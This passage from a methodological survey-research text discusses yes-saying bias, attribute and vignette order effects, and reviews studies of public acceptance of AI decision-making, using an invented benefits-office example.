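Adding the two equations gives 100 + 2b = 112, so b is 6 points and true acceptance is 56 percent. Averaging the 62 percent who would allow the system and the 50 percent who would not forbid it gives the same figure. This average uses everyone's answers, so splitting the sample does not reduce precision.

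The calculation is right only if yes-saying adds the same amount to the yes answers on both questions. Suppose instead that 12 percent of people say yes to everything and the rest answer sincerely. Then 50 percent of the public sincerely answer that they accept the system, 38 percent that they reject it, and we don't know what the other 12 percent think. True acceptance is 62 percent if all of them accept the system and 50 percent if none do, so the estimate of 56 percent is right only if half of them do.

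The calculation can also be wrong because "forbid" is a strong word. Suppose 10 percent of people dislike the system but would not ban it, so they say no to both questions. The second equation becomes (90 − A) + b = 50, and the solution is 51 percent acceptance with 11 points of yes-saying. The survey results would still be 62 and 50 percent, so the researcher could not detect the difference from those two numbers.

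Yes-saying may have little to do with the result of Rugg's experiment. With 25 percent answering yes to "allow" and 54 percent to "forbid", the original equations give a b of −10.5 points. This preference for "no" could reflect indifference, a reluctance to ban things, or both. A value of b near zero would not prove that answers are unbiased, because yes-saying and a reluctance to forbid may cancel out.

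The assumption is also bound to fail for very popular or unpopular systems. If 98 percent of people accept the system in a vignette, yes-saying can add at most 2 percentage points to "allow" but many more to "forbid".

Other pairs of opposites do not reliably behave like "allow" and "forbid". Kamoen and colleagues report that earlier studies mostly found yes-saying for other pairs, such as whether advertising results in better or poorer products. In each of their own twelve experiments, about 200 readers rated how far they agreed that a text was, for example, "personal" or "impersonal". For five of the thirteen pairs, readers disagreed with the negative word more than they agreed with the positive one. The difference for "personal" and "impersonal" averaged 0.59 points on a scale of roughly seven points, but varied a lot between experiments. Researchers therefore have to test the exact words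 they use in a survey.

Yes-saying biases attribute effects less than acceptance shares. If it adds 6 points to every vignette's acceptance share, those points cancel when the researcher subtracts one share from another. If 12 percent of people say yes to everything, the measured effect is slightly too small, because only the other 88 percent react to who decides. An effect of 22 points in the whole sample would then be 25 points among those who react.

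Each respondent should see only "allow" or only "forbid" throughout the deck. Someone who has answered four questions about allowing AI could easily miss that the fifth is about forbidding it. The researcher could also name both options in a single question, "Should the government allow this or forbid it?" In the experiments by Kamoen and colleagues, questions that named both ends of the scale got much the same answers as positively worded ones. Naming both options removes the word "yes", but "forbid" is still the stronger verb, and respondents who are indifferent still have to choose one.

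### The order of attributes

Four kinds of order can affect answers in a vignette survey: the order of attributes within a vignette, of vignettes within a deck, of answer options, and of the vignettes relative to the rest of the questionnaire. Researchers have tested attribute order most directly.

In *First equals most important?*, Auspurg and Jäckle (2012) had about 300 social science students at three German universities rate whether each of 20 invented employees was paid fairly, too little or too much. A table listed either eight or twelve attributes for each employee. For one random group of students, the table began with personal details such as sex and age, and for the other it began with education and work.

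The order of the attributes made no detectable difference to their effects as a whole when there were eight (F = 0.82, p = 0.59), but it did when there were twelve (F = 2.06, p = 0.013). In the clearest case, students thought that long-serving employees should earn less than newcomers when the attributes came in one order, and more when they came in the other. Work experience ranked fifth in importance in one order and eleventh in the other.

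In one order, the students' answers implied that men should earn 7.2 percent more than women for the same work, and in the other, 0.7 percent more. Chance alone could have produced this contrast, because neither the effect of sex in each order nor the difference between the two was distinguishable from zero.

Auspurg and Jäckle did not find that the first attribute got the most weight, though they had expected it to because people read early items more carefully. All the clear effects involved attributes in the middle of the table, so a researcher cannot predict from an attribute's position whether its effect will be too large or too small.

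Difficulty seems to matter more. Even with eight attributes, asking a second question about each employee produced an order effect, though it was barely significant (p = 0.049). With twelve attributes, the effects were strong among students who found the task difficult and undetectable among those who found it easy. They also looked somewhat larger among students who agreed that it is hard to know what is just anymore. If that pattern is real, order effects could be a problem in surveys about AI, where many respondents have no firm opinion.

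Düval and Hinz (2020), in *Different Order, Different Results?*, gave a simpler task to a broader public. They drew a random sample from the population register of Konstanz, a German city, and analysed 3,119 judgements by 787 people aged 18 to 83. Each person read descriptions of four students and rated whether the state should give each student a scholarship of €500 a month. The descriptions presented seven attributes in running text, in one of four orders.

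Düval and Hinz found no overall order effect (F = 0.86, p = 0.70), and none among older or less educated people in particular. Of 66 comparisons between attribute effects in different orders, three were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance. But in all three, the attribute had more influence when it came last, just before the question. They advise against ending a vignette with the attribute the researcher expects to matter most. They could not test the effect of putting an attribute first, because every description began with the student's name.

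The benefits vignettes have only four short attributes, so their order probably matters little. But every vignette ends with the sentence on whether the applicant can appeal to a person, and that position might slightly inflate the effect of appeals on respondents' answers. To check, the researcher can write a second version that puts this sentence before the one about explanations, and give each version to a random half of respondents.

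Keeping one order throughout each person's deck is better than reshuffling it for every vignette. Auspurg and Jäckle cite two market research experiments in which people judged less reliably when the order changed between the first and last description, perhaps because the changes confused them.

### The order of vignettes

A respondent who has just read about an AI system that refuses housing support without explanation or appeal may find the next system generous by comparison. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such order effects with moral dilemmas, especially ones in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. People tend to find diverting the trolley with a switch more acceptable than pushing a man in front of it.

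In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such pairs in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two cases alike. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups, and the order of the cases also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Since order affects even experts, a benefits researcher cannot assume that careful respondents will be unaffected.

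Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, looked for an order effect in an ordinary factorial survey. They asked 408 students at 27 German universities to each judge the pay of 20 invented employees, which produced 7,895 ratings. A randomly chosen group of students saw the employees in random order. The others first saw the two most extreme cases, one employee who was grossly underpaid and one who was grossly overpaid, and then the rest in random order. Some researchers recommend starting with extremes so that respondents learn early what the ends of the rating scale are for.

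Across all attributes, effects were similar whether the extreme cases came first or the order was random. Among students who used an 11-point rating scale, the effects of education and number of children were somewhat larger when the extremes came first. But these differences disappeared when the researchers used a statistical model that accounts for respondents being unable to give ratings beyond the ends of the scale. They recommend random order because it is simpler and doesn't require guessing which cases respondents will find extreme.

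The result is reassuring for surveys about pay, but it does not rule out order effects elsewhere. Both groups saw 18 of the 20 employees in random order, so the experiment tested only the effect of two cases at the start. Students also know roughly what doctors and hairdressers earn, so they can judge pay by a standard from outside the survey. Most people lack a comparable standard for AI in a benefits office, so they may have to form one from the first few vignettes.

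### What random order can and cannot do

Random order prevents any vignette from always benefiting or suffering from its place in the deck. In that respect, Sauer and colleagues are right that it neutralises possible effects of a fixed order, such as carry-over from one vignette to the next. But individual answers still contain order effects, and averaging does not always remove them from the attribute effect.

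A deck of two vignettes is enough to show why. In one, AI alone decides on housing support, and in the other, a human advised by AI does. Suppose that 40 percent accept AI alone when they judge it first, and 60 percent accept the human-led system when they judge that first. Half the respondents see the vignettes in each order. These invented figures show three ways in which the first vignette might influence the answer to the second:

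| How the first vignette affects the second answer | AI alone, judged second | Human-led, judged second | Effect when judged second | Effect with random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes stricter | 34% | 54% | 20 points | 20 points |
| People contrast the two systems | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 30 points |
| 30 percent of people repeat their first answer | 46% | 54% | 8 points | 14 points |

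If everyone becomes stricter by the same amount, random order does not distort the attribute effect. If AI alone always came first, the researcher would compare 40 percent with 54 percent and find an effect of only 14 points. Random order gives an effect of 20 points, the same as in the first answers, though both acceptance shares are 3 points lower.

Random order does not restore the 20 points in the other two cases. When people contrast the systems, they judge AI alone more harshly and the human-led system more favorably if it comes second, so averaging the two positions gives a difference of 30 points. When some people repeat their first answer to seem consistent or to save effort, the difference is smaller than it is in first answers alone. In general, random order keeps the estimate of an attribute's effect accurate only if the order shifts answers by the same amount for every level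 of the attribute.

The researcher can test for this by comparing first answers with later ones. No other vignette has influenced a person's first answer, and random assignment makes the people who start with AI alone comparable to those who start with a human decision. In the benefits survey, about 470 people start with each. If their first answers show that a human decision raises acceptance by 22 points, that estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points. The researcher then estimates the effect again from the other 6,580 answers. In a regression, the coefficient on the product of "human decision" and "later vignette" is the difference between the two estimates.

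With 940 respondents, the survey can reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 points or more, so "no significant order effect" would be weak evidence that the effects are equal. The report should give the first-answer effect and its margin of error beside the overall effect.

A narrower test measures carry-over directly, using the roughly 470 people whose second vignette has AI deciding alone. About 270 of them will have started with a human decision and 200 with AI alone. If the first group accepts AI alone less often than the second, people are probably contrasting the two vignettes. The researcher should adjust for the other attributes of both vignettes, because the deck's design makes some pairs more common than others.

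Even a clear difference between the first and later answers does not show that the later ones are wrong. Someone who reads first about AI deciding alone may not consider that a human could decide instead. By the fourth vignette, that person knows the alternatives and may have a better-informed opinion. The first answers are the better guide if the office wants to predict how people will react when they first hear of a new system, and the later answers are better if it wants to know which arrangement people prefer after seeing several. Telling respondents before the first vignette which features will vary can narrow the gap.

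First answers also pose a problem because people are still learning the task. In the study by Sauer and colleagues, students got faster until about the fourth vignette and then kept a steady speed. Auspurg and Jäckle found that the order of attributes mattered most in the first five vignettes and, when there were twelve attributes, in the last five, where tiredness may play a part. A practice vignette on an unrelated subject, such as library fines, would let people get used to the format without giving them a standard for judging AI.

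### Answer options and earlier questions

The order of "yes" and "no" is the easiest to control. According to research reviewed by Auspurg and Jäckle, people tend to favour options near the top of a list when they read it and the last options when they hear it. The researcher can put "yes" first for a random half of respondents and "no" first for the rest, keeping each person's order the same throughout. If the order effect is equally strong in both halves, it cancels out of the average.

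Questions asked before the vignettes are harder to deal with, because shuffling the vignettes doesn't help. If the questionnaire opens with questions about computer errors that left families without benefits, everyone will have those errors in mind for all eight vignettes. Acceptance might fall everywhere or only where AI decides alone, and the second would inflate the effect of a human decision. Since every respondent saw the same opening questions, researchers couldn't detect the distortion from the data.

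The simplest precaution is to put the vignettes before any questions about AI, government or personal experience of benefits. If the researcher needs to ask some of those questions first, for example to find enough claimants, a random half of respondents could get the remaining questions before the vignettes and the other half after. Auspurg and Jäckle note that, despite hundreds of experiments on question and answer order, researchers still cannot predict well when order effects will occur. Testing for them within the survey is therefore more useful than relying on a general rule.

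### Crossing the wording with the order

A person who clicks "yes" on the benefits question is choosing a word, a place on the screen and a verdict at once. Switching from "allow" to "forbid" cannot by itself show which of these caused the extra yeses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) presents a way to separate the three for large language models, and human surveys could copy much of the design.

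Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, which ran in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The main study had 1.35 million trials. In the basic test, each model answered whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate trial, whether it opposed it. Half the questions listed "yes" before "no", and the rest reversed the order.

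The same crossing for people needs four versions of the benefits question. These invented figures average out to the 62 and 50 percent in the earlier example:

| | "Yes" comes first | "No" comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes to "allow" | 65% | 59% | 62% |
| Say yes to "forbid" | 53% | 47% | 50% |

When "yes" comes first, 65 percent would allow the system, but only 47 percent would not forbid it, a gap of 18 points. When "no" comes first, the figures are 59 and 53 percent, a gap of 6 points. Huang's formulas split the first gap into two parts:

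part due to the word = (18 + 6) / 2 = 12 points

part due to the position = (18 − 6) / 2 = 6 points

Each gap compares two acceptance shares that the bias moves in opposite directions, so the bias in a single share is half the bias in the gap. The word "yes" adds 6 points to an option's share, as in the earlier calculation, and being listed first adds 3. A researcher who always listed "yes" first would have estimated 9 points of yes-saying and wrongly attributed 3 of them to respondents' agreeableness instead of the order of the options. The 6 points still include any effect of the difference between the verbs, such as a reluctance to forbid.

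Huang added a third factor to separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict. The models answered with the letter A or B instead, and A stood for yes in some versions and no in others. Crossing this factor with the verb and the order gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. With "yes" and "no" removed from the answers and the letters and positions balanced, a model may still tend to answer in the affirmative, whether asked if it approves of the action or if it opposes it. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment. It is separate from the model's view of the action, which would lead it to affirm one question and reject the other.

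Reversing a question only once can mislead. Huang measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no bias and −1 means that the model always answers "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. Its verdict attachment was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08 but the largest verdict attachment, at +0.42, which a check that only reversed the question would have missed.

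That last figure came from pairs of questions that differed only in "approve" and "oppose". When Huang replaced the whole question with one about the opposite action, the model's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the attachment therefore depended on how Huang had reversed the question. Survey researchers also have to choose how to reverse a question. "Should the government forbid AI from deciding?" and "Should the government require a human to decide?" both reverse the original, but they may produce different results.

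Huang also found that the biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and disappeared where it clearly favoured one side. Researchers could test whether yes-saying in people is likewise stronger for contested vignettes than for clear ones. If it is, subtracting one acceptance share from another won't cancel it out.

The biases differed between models, and sometimes between settings of the same model. Because the models share no common pattern, their biases are not evidence of how people answer, such as whether the public leans towards "no".

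The design also needs a change to work with people. Each of Huang's trials started afresh, so the same model could answer both versions of a question without remembering the first. A person who sees both will probably notice and try to be consistent, so the benefits researcher should assign each version to a different random group. Crossing the verb with the option order gives four groups of 235 people, and each comparison still uses all 940, since half see each verb and half see each order. The letters A and B are less suitable for a public survey because people would have to keep checking which letter means what, and their mistakes would add to the errors the researcher is trying to measure.

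## What surveys about AI decisions have found

Several research teams have run surveys similar to the invented one about the benefits office. People generally accept AI more readily when a human takes part in the decision, when the system makes few mistakes and when somebody can check how it works. The teams disagree about how much each factor matters, in large part because they chose different levels and worded their vignettes differently.

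### A human or a machine

Schenk and colleagues compared human and AI decision-makers directly. Each of their 578 German-speaking respondents judged six vignettes in which a self-learning AI, a simple computer program or a human diagnosed cancer, selected job applicants or checked facts for a newspaper. The vignettes also varied whether the decision turned out well, whether the agent gave reasons and whether it served people with a migration background worse than others. Respondents rated the use of the agent from 1 (extremely morally questionable) to 7 (not questionable at all).

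Respondents rated human decision-makers 1.17 points higher than AI. A bad outcome lowered the rating by 1.10 points and bias lowered it by 1.05, while giving reasons raised it by 0.53. A human decision with a bad outcome was therefore about as acceptable as an AI decision with a good one. Respondents rated AI and a simple program almost the same, so they seem to have objected to machines in general rather than to AI in particular.

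The separate results for each agent show that the size of humans' lead over AI depended on the case. The lead was about 0.9 points wider for cancer diagnosis than for fact-checking. It shrank from roughly 1.7 points to 0.7 when the decisions were biased, because bias lowered humans' scores by 1.74 points and AI's by only 0.77. Perhaps people blame a biased human more because they think a human ought to know better.

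Two features of the vignettes may have widened the lead. The machines always worked without supervision, so respondents never judged a human advised by AI. The vignettes also gave the outcome of one decision but not the agent's overall error rate, so respondents may have assumed that AI makes more mistakes. That assumption probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since the job seekers in the AI-hiring study strongly preferred human decisions even though the researchers told them the error rate.

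People may also think that a machine lacks empathy. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, gave 793 Swiss university students vignettes in which AI alone decides whether to convict someone of a minor assault. The vignettes independently varied whether the AI always decides identical cases identically and whether it can empathise with the accused and the victim. On a five-point scale, consistency raised permissibility ratings by 0.26 points, and empathy raised them by 0.45. Empathy mattered more to students who highly valued their relationships with others.

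Schenk measured permissibility with two statements, one that it is right for the AI to decide and one that the AI should not be allowed to decide. Averaging them largely cancels acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, but it merges a moral judgement with a policy preference. No vignette had a human judge, so the study cannot show whether an empathetic AI would be as acceptable as a human.

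### Oversight or accuracy

In a survey of German hospital care, accuracy mattered more than who decides. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, used a panel recruited by probability sampling and analysed answers from 3,030 people, collected between December 2023 and February 2024. Each person judged one vignette about diagnosis and one about treatment. These are the effects on support for AI in diagnosis, on a seven-point scale turned round here so that higher numbers mean more support:

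| Change to the hospital's AI | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Doctors decide with the AI, instead of the AI deciding alone | +0.41 |
| The AI errs less often than doctors, instead of equally often | +0.70 |
| The AI errs more often than doctors, instead of equally often | −0.78 |
| Doctors can neither trace nor monitor what it does, instead of both | −0.86 |
| Costs double over ten years, instead of staying the same | −0.47 |
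| Costs halve over ten years, instead of staying the same | No clear effect |

The results for treatment were very similar. Kühne and colleagues call reliability the most important attribute because it explained up to 10.5 percent of the variation in answers, compared with at most 4 percent for transparency and 1.3 percent for autonomy. This ranking depends on which levels of each attribute the survey used. Reliability had one level worse than doctors and one better, which together moved support by 1.48 points. Without the better level, reliability would have mattered slightly less than transparency.

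The transparency attribute also partly covered human control, because its levels combined whether doctors could trace the AI's decisions with whether anyone monitored it. Respondents who mainly wanted humans to monitor the AI would have reacted to that attribute, so the 0.41 points for autonomy probably understate how much people care about oversight.

The published effects allow a rough estimate of average support for particular arrangements, assuming that the attributes do not interact, costs stay the same and doctors can trace and monitor the AI. The midpoint of the scale is 4.

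| | Doctors decide with the AI | The AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI errs less often than doctors | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| The AI errs more often than doctors | 3.7 | 3.3 |

On this estimate, people lean towards an accurate AI that decides alone and against an inaccurate one that works with doctors. They prefer a human to decide, but on average they don't insist on it, at least where doctors can monitor the system. A minority might still refuse any decision made by AI alone.

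Humans' lead over the machine in the first study was nearly three times as large as this effect of autonomy, but Schenk and colleagues compared a machine with a human who used no AI, while Kühne and colleagues compared two ways of using AI. Respondents also gave more weight to humans in the medical study by Ploug and colleagues mentioned earlier. According to Kühne and colleagues, about 1,000 Danes in that study chose between hospitals that differed in whether physicians had ultimate responsibility.

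### Who gets the data and who writes the rules

Evidence about which organisations people trust with AI is much less clear. Tran and colleagues gave each ChatGPT user in their study 30 vignettes, drawn at random from 10,080 combinations of seven attributes, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Respondents rated how appropriate the sharing described in each vignette was, from 0 to 100.

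Only the safeguards had a clear effect, and it was small. Collecting the data without telling users lowered the appropriateness rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. The text and the results table disagree on whether identifying details affected appropriateness, but the figures in the table imply that they did. Changing the recipient from a hospital to any other recipient, including an insurance company, a government agency or a big technology company, changed the rating by no more than 1.3 points.

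Tran and colleagues suggest that people apply the same basic expectations whoever receives the data. At least two other explanations are possible. After twenty vignettes of seven attributes each, some respondents may have been skimming, which would shrink every effect. The recipient may also matter only in combination with the purpose. If people gave 60 points to a hospital that assesses mental health and to a technology company that improves its product, but only 30 points when the two swapped purposes, each recipient would average 45. The measured effect of the recipient would then be zero, even though people care a great deal about which recipient has which purpose. The earlier study of privacy at universities fits the second explanation, since its respondents judged the same student data very differently depending on who received it and under what conditions.

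Lundgren and Tallberg studied the related question of who should write the rules for AI. Their 14,239 respondents in seven countries each chose between nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 points, and the gap was about the same for all three topics. It was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Respondents in China also favored safety, but the difference there could have been due to chance.

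Respondents preferred government rules to rules written by technology firms by only about 3 points, and this preference changed with the order of the topics. It was 4 points stronger on the second topic a person saw than on the first, and 3 points stronger on the third than on the first. Since the average was about 3 points, the preference on the first topic must have been less than 1 point. Respondents may have thought more about who should be in charge as they went on, or simply settled on a rule for choosing quickly. The preference for safety did not depend on the order, so it can be reported with much more confidence.

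### Studies of whole uses of AI

Other researchers describe a large number of realistic uses and ask people to judge each as a whole. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would hand over to an AI agent, a program that can make decisions and act on a person's behalf. Each respondent judged nine of the 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life.

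The answers ranged from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health the lowest, at 1.51. Nearly a third of the answers about mental health were "none". Across all tasks, people trusted human workers (3.41 out of 5) and teams of humans and AI (3.43) more than AI agents alone (3.02).

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", with the AI doing much of the work and a human keeping control. Respondents' open-ended answers only partly support this. Two-thirds asked the AI to help or work alongside the person, but only 8.8 percent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override its actions. People who had wanted no AI at all did not get this question, so the figure leaves out those most likely to insist on human control.

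Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, came closest to asking a forced yes-no question. They asked 197 people whether developers should build a particular AI system, how confident they were in their answer, and what would change their mind. Five of the ten systems took over a job, such as lawyer, telemarketer or the interviewer who determines eligibility for government programmes, and the other five gave personal health advice. People accepted the systems that took over jobs less readily than the health ones, and disagreed about them more.

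Mun and colleagues distinguished people who weighed a system's advantages and disadvantages from people who appealed to a rule, for example that a certain job needs human empathy. People who rejected a system appealed to rules more often than those who accepted it. If this also holds in the benefits office, a lower error rate might persuade people who weigh advantages and disadvantages but do little to persuade those who appeal to a rule.

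Eriksson and colleagues tried to predict which of 100 uses of AI people would accept. Each respondent judged 12 uses, ticking whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rating how acceptable it was. The researchers fitted a model to 99 uses, predicted the average rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for every use. Predictions from the five qualities were very accurate.

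Perceived risk predicts whether people accept a use of AI, but this does not show that making a system less risky would make it acceptable. Respondents may call a use risky because they already dislike it, and those who have just ticked "dishonest" may rate the use low to be consistent. Eriksson and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who did not when measuring the use's qualities. These qualities still predicted acceptance, but the risk measure recorded respondents' opinions, and the researchers did not vary the risk itself.

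### What crossing adds and what it costs

Travel bookings and mental-health support differ in how much harm a mistake can do, how private the information is and how much empathy the task needs, so Wheeler and colleagues cannot tell which of these made people reluctant to hand over mental-health support. Mun and colleagues selected jobs by the education they require, but a lawyer and a telemarketer differ in much more than that. Crossing these features, so that each varies independently of the others, would separate their effects.

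Some combinations of factors are hard to take seriously. Tran and colleagues' design could produce a vignette in which a hospital in China receives someone's conversations about their job to fight terrorism. Schenk asked students to imagine a computer that shares the feelings of the accused, although researchers widely agreed that no existing AI could do so. People may judge such cases less carefully, or imagine something more familiar instead.

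A researcher could combine the two approaches by taking a dozen realistic uses from a list like that of Eriksson and colleagues and describing each with AI deciding alone and with a human deciding. Schenk and colleagues did something similar with three uses, which let them show that humans' lead over AI was wider in medicine than in journalism.

### The findings by attribute

The table gives effects on acceptance, support or choice. The scales differ, so it is safer to compare the direction of the effects than their size.

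| Attribute | Comparison | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A human instead of unsupervised AI | Schenk and colleagues | +1.17 on a 7-point scale |
| Human control | Doctors decide with AI, instead of AI alone | Kühne and colleagues | +0.41 on a 7-point scale |
| Stakes | AI diagnoses cancer instead of checking facts | Schenk and colleagues | −0.49 on a 7-point scale |
| Stakes | Mental-health support instead of travel (not crossed) | Wheeler and colleagues | −0.89 on a 5-point scale |
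| Transparency | The AI gives reasons instead of none | Schenk and colleagues | +0.52 on a 7-point scale |
| Transparency | Doctors can trace and monitor the AI, instead of neither | Kühne and colleagues | +0.86 on a 7-point scale |
| Accuracy | The AI's decision turns out well instead of badly | Schenk and colleagues | +1.12 on a 7-point scale |
| Accuracy | The AI errs less often than doctors, instead of more often | Kühne and colleagues | +1.48 on a 7-point scale |
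| Who runs it | A top-ranked organisation uses the AI, instead of a bottom-ranked one | Schenk and colleagues | +0.20 on a 7-point scale |
| Who runs it | Other recipients of chatbot data instead of a hospital | Tran and colleagues | No clear effect |
| Who runs it | Government writes the rules instead of technology firms | Lundgren and Tallberg | About +3 percentage points |

Human control has the broadest support. German speakers preferred it in ratings, Danes in choices between hospitals, and American job seekers in both choices and ratings. But Schenk and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no difference in moral permissibility between humans and AI. Accuracy mattered in every study here that crossed it with other factors, though its rank among those factors depended on the levels tested.

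Transparency has an effect in the same direction across the surveys, but they define it differently. A patient who receives reasons may be able to challenge a diagnosis, while a system that only doctors can trace doesn't directly help the patient. The tasks that people are reluctant to give to AI are often personal as well as important. Studies of whole tasks cannot separate the effects of the two, so we can't conclude from them that high stakes alone make AI unacceptable.

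### Which checks the researchers made

None of the eight studies in this section deliberately repeated a vignette to measure repeat agreement, but Lundgren and Tallberg may have the necessary data. Their eight possible proposals make 28 pairs, and each person judged three pairs on each topic. If the software drew the pairs independently, about 4,600 pairs should have come up a second time for the same person on the same topic. Some of these repeats would follow directly after the original, when people could easily remember their answer, so the measured agreement would probably be an upper limit. It would still be the first measure of repeat agreement for preferences about AI regulation.

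Researchers checked order effects more often. Schenk and colleagues found no significant change in the effects of agent type or organisational ranking from early to late vignettes. When they analysed human agents separately, however, ratings rose by 0.08 points with each additional vignette, while ratings of AI did not rise. Lundgren and Tallberg tested the order of the topics and also found that people chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8 percent of the time. That advantage is nearly as large as that of safety over innovation. It does not bias the attribute effects, because every level appeared equally often first and second.

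The researchers could not test for one possible order effect, because all respondents answered whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and whether it needs regulation before they saw any proposals. These questions may have made people think about danger and strengthened their preference for safety. The regulation question also asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is stated, may have raised the strong support for regulation in all seven countries.

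No team offered "unsure" or "it depends" as an answer. Most used scales with a middle position, which respondents can choose because they are torn, indifferent or uninformed. Mun and colleagues measured confidence, which at least separates a firm yes from a hesitant one. For the German hospital survey, Kühne and colleagues excluded more than one in six of the 3,674 people who took part in the wave because they had not answered all the relevant questions. Some of those people may have had no view.

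### Does any norm recur?

Surveys with different samples and response formats have found that people want a human to take part in consequential decisions, and want an AI system to make no more mistakes than the people it replaces. These preferences recur often enough to call their direction robust, even without repeat tests, because random changes in respondents' answers normally shrink an effect without reversing it.

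The evidence for both comes mainly from Germany, Denmark and the United States. The seven-country survey did not vary human control, so it is not evidence that Indians or Brazilians want a human to decide. It does show that a preference for safety over innovation extends well beyond the West, though the preference is weaker in India and uncertain in China. Lundgren and Tallberg found the same general pattern in choices and ratings, but respondents chose between and rated the same pairs of proposals, so the two results are not independent. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they use rating scales differently, so a cut-off such as 5 out of 7 would not mean the same thing in each country.

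It is harder to say what the public would permit, because none of the studies gives the share of people who would allow AI to decide alone under stated conditions. All five crossed studies used ratings or paired choices, and the one that asked for a yes or no did not cross its attributes. The average rating in Schenk and colleagues' study was 3.5, slightly on the questionable side of a scale from 1 to 7, whose midpoint is 4. They describe 3.5 as the midpoint, which could easily mislead readers about whether the public accepts AI.

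A government could reasonably use these studies to decide which safeguards to consider. But it would need its own survey to set a rule for benefits decisions, especially since accuracy seems to make up for a lack of human control in some settings.

### How views may change with experience

These studies were also run at different stages in the spread of AI. In the study about criminal courts, three-quarters of the students were at the University of Zurich, where Schenk surveyed them in autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Wheeler and colleagues ran their survey between April and July 2026, and more than half of the respondents used language models every day. Comparing the two studies would not show how opinion changed, because both the questions and the people were different.

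Several researchers have compared people with more and less experience of AI at one point in time. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience accepted more uses of AI, partly because they saw the moral qualities of those uses differently. After adjusting for trust, attitudes and other differences, the researchers in the delegation study found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

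Acceptance may not rise much as more people use AI. People who like AI are more likely to try it, so some of the 0.16-point difference between users and non-users probably existed before they had any experience. Even if experience caused all of it, average acceptance would go up by only 0.08 points if the share of people who have used AI for a task rose from 20 to 70 percent. The true effect could be larger, because experience may increase trust and the analysis holds trust constant.

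Knowledge may also make people more critical. Mun and colleagues found lower acceptance among people familiar with the ethics of AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg found stronger support for regulation among people who knew more about AI. The two-wave survey described at the beginning, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, is consistent with this. Its title reports a fall in acceptance during a period when far more people were getting to know AI, whereas the comparisons between users and non-users would suggest a rise. But the hiring figure given earlier changed only slightly.

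Views could also change suddenly. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally prefer safety more strongly. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where accidents have sharply changed public opinion. A widely reported AI failure could therefore increase the effect of safeguards within weeks, and years of uneventful use might slowly reduce it.

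Attribute effects can change even if people's values do not. Suppose a woman wants whichever decision-maker rejects fewer qualified applicants. In 2023 she assumes this is the official, and by 2026 she assumes it is the AI. If the vignettes leave out accuracy, she will seem to have stopped caring about human control, but her answers can stay the same if the vignettes state the error rate.

To separate these kinds of change, researchers need to give the same crossed vignettes to the same people again. The German hospital study is a good one to repeat first, because Kühne and colleagues ran it within a panel surveyed four times a year. They could repeat the vignettes after a few weeks to measure ordinary switching, and again after a year or two. If answers differed more over the longer gap, the extra difference would show how many people had changed their views. In each wave, they could also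 ask whether members had used AI for medical advice and how accurate they believed it to be, which would help explain why views changed.

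## Checking survey norms against what people do

In a hypothetical case, a woman answers no three times in one month to the vignette about AI deciding alone on housing support. The benefits office then introduces such a system and lets applicants choose between a decision by AI tomorrow and one by an official in eight weeks. She chooses the AI because her rent is due on Friday.

Her answer was stable, but it did not predict her choice. The vignette left out the waiting time, and saying no had no consequences for her. She may have said no partly because it seemed the decent thing to say. She was also judging what the office should be allowed to do, not predicting her own conduct, and the two can differ, as when people use a tax loophole that they want parliament to close.

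Even when people predict their own behaviour, they are often wrong. Petzold and Wolbring's *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* cites a meta-analysis in which intentions and behaviour correlated at only 0.47.

### The Swiss citizenship votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let voters decide by secret ballot whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, education and country of origin, and voted yes or no. This closely resembled a vignette survey, but with real consequences. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes to find out which survey format comes closest to what voters did.

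In 2014, they drew a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Each respondent saw ten screens of invented applicants in one of five formats. The applicants varied on seven attributes, which closely matched those in the leaflets. The researchers analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in these referendums.

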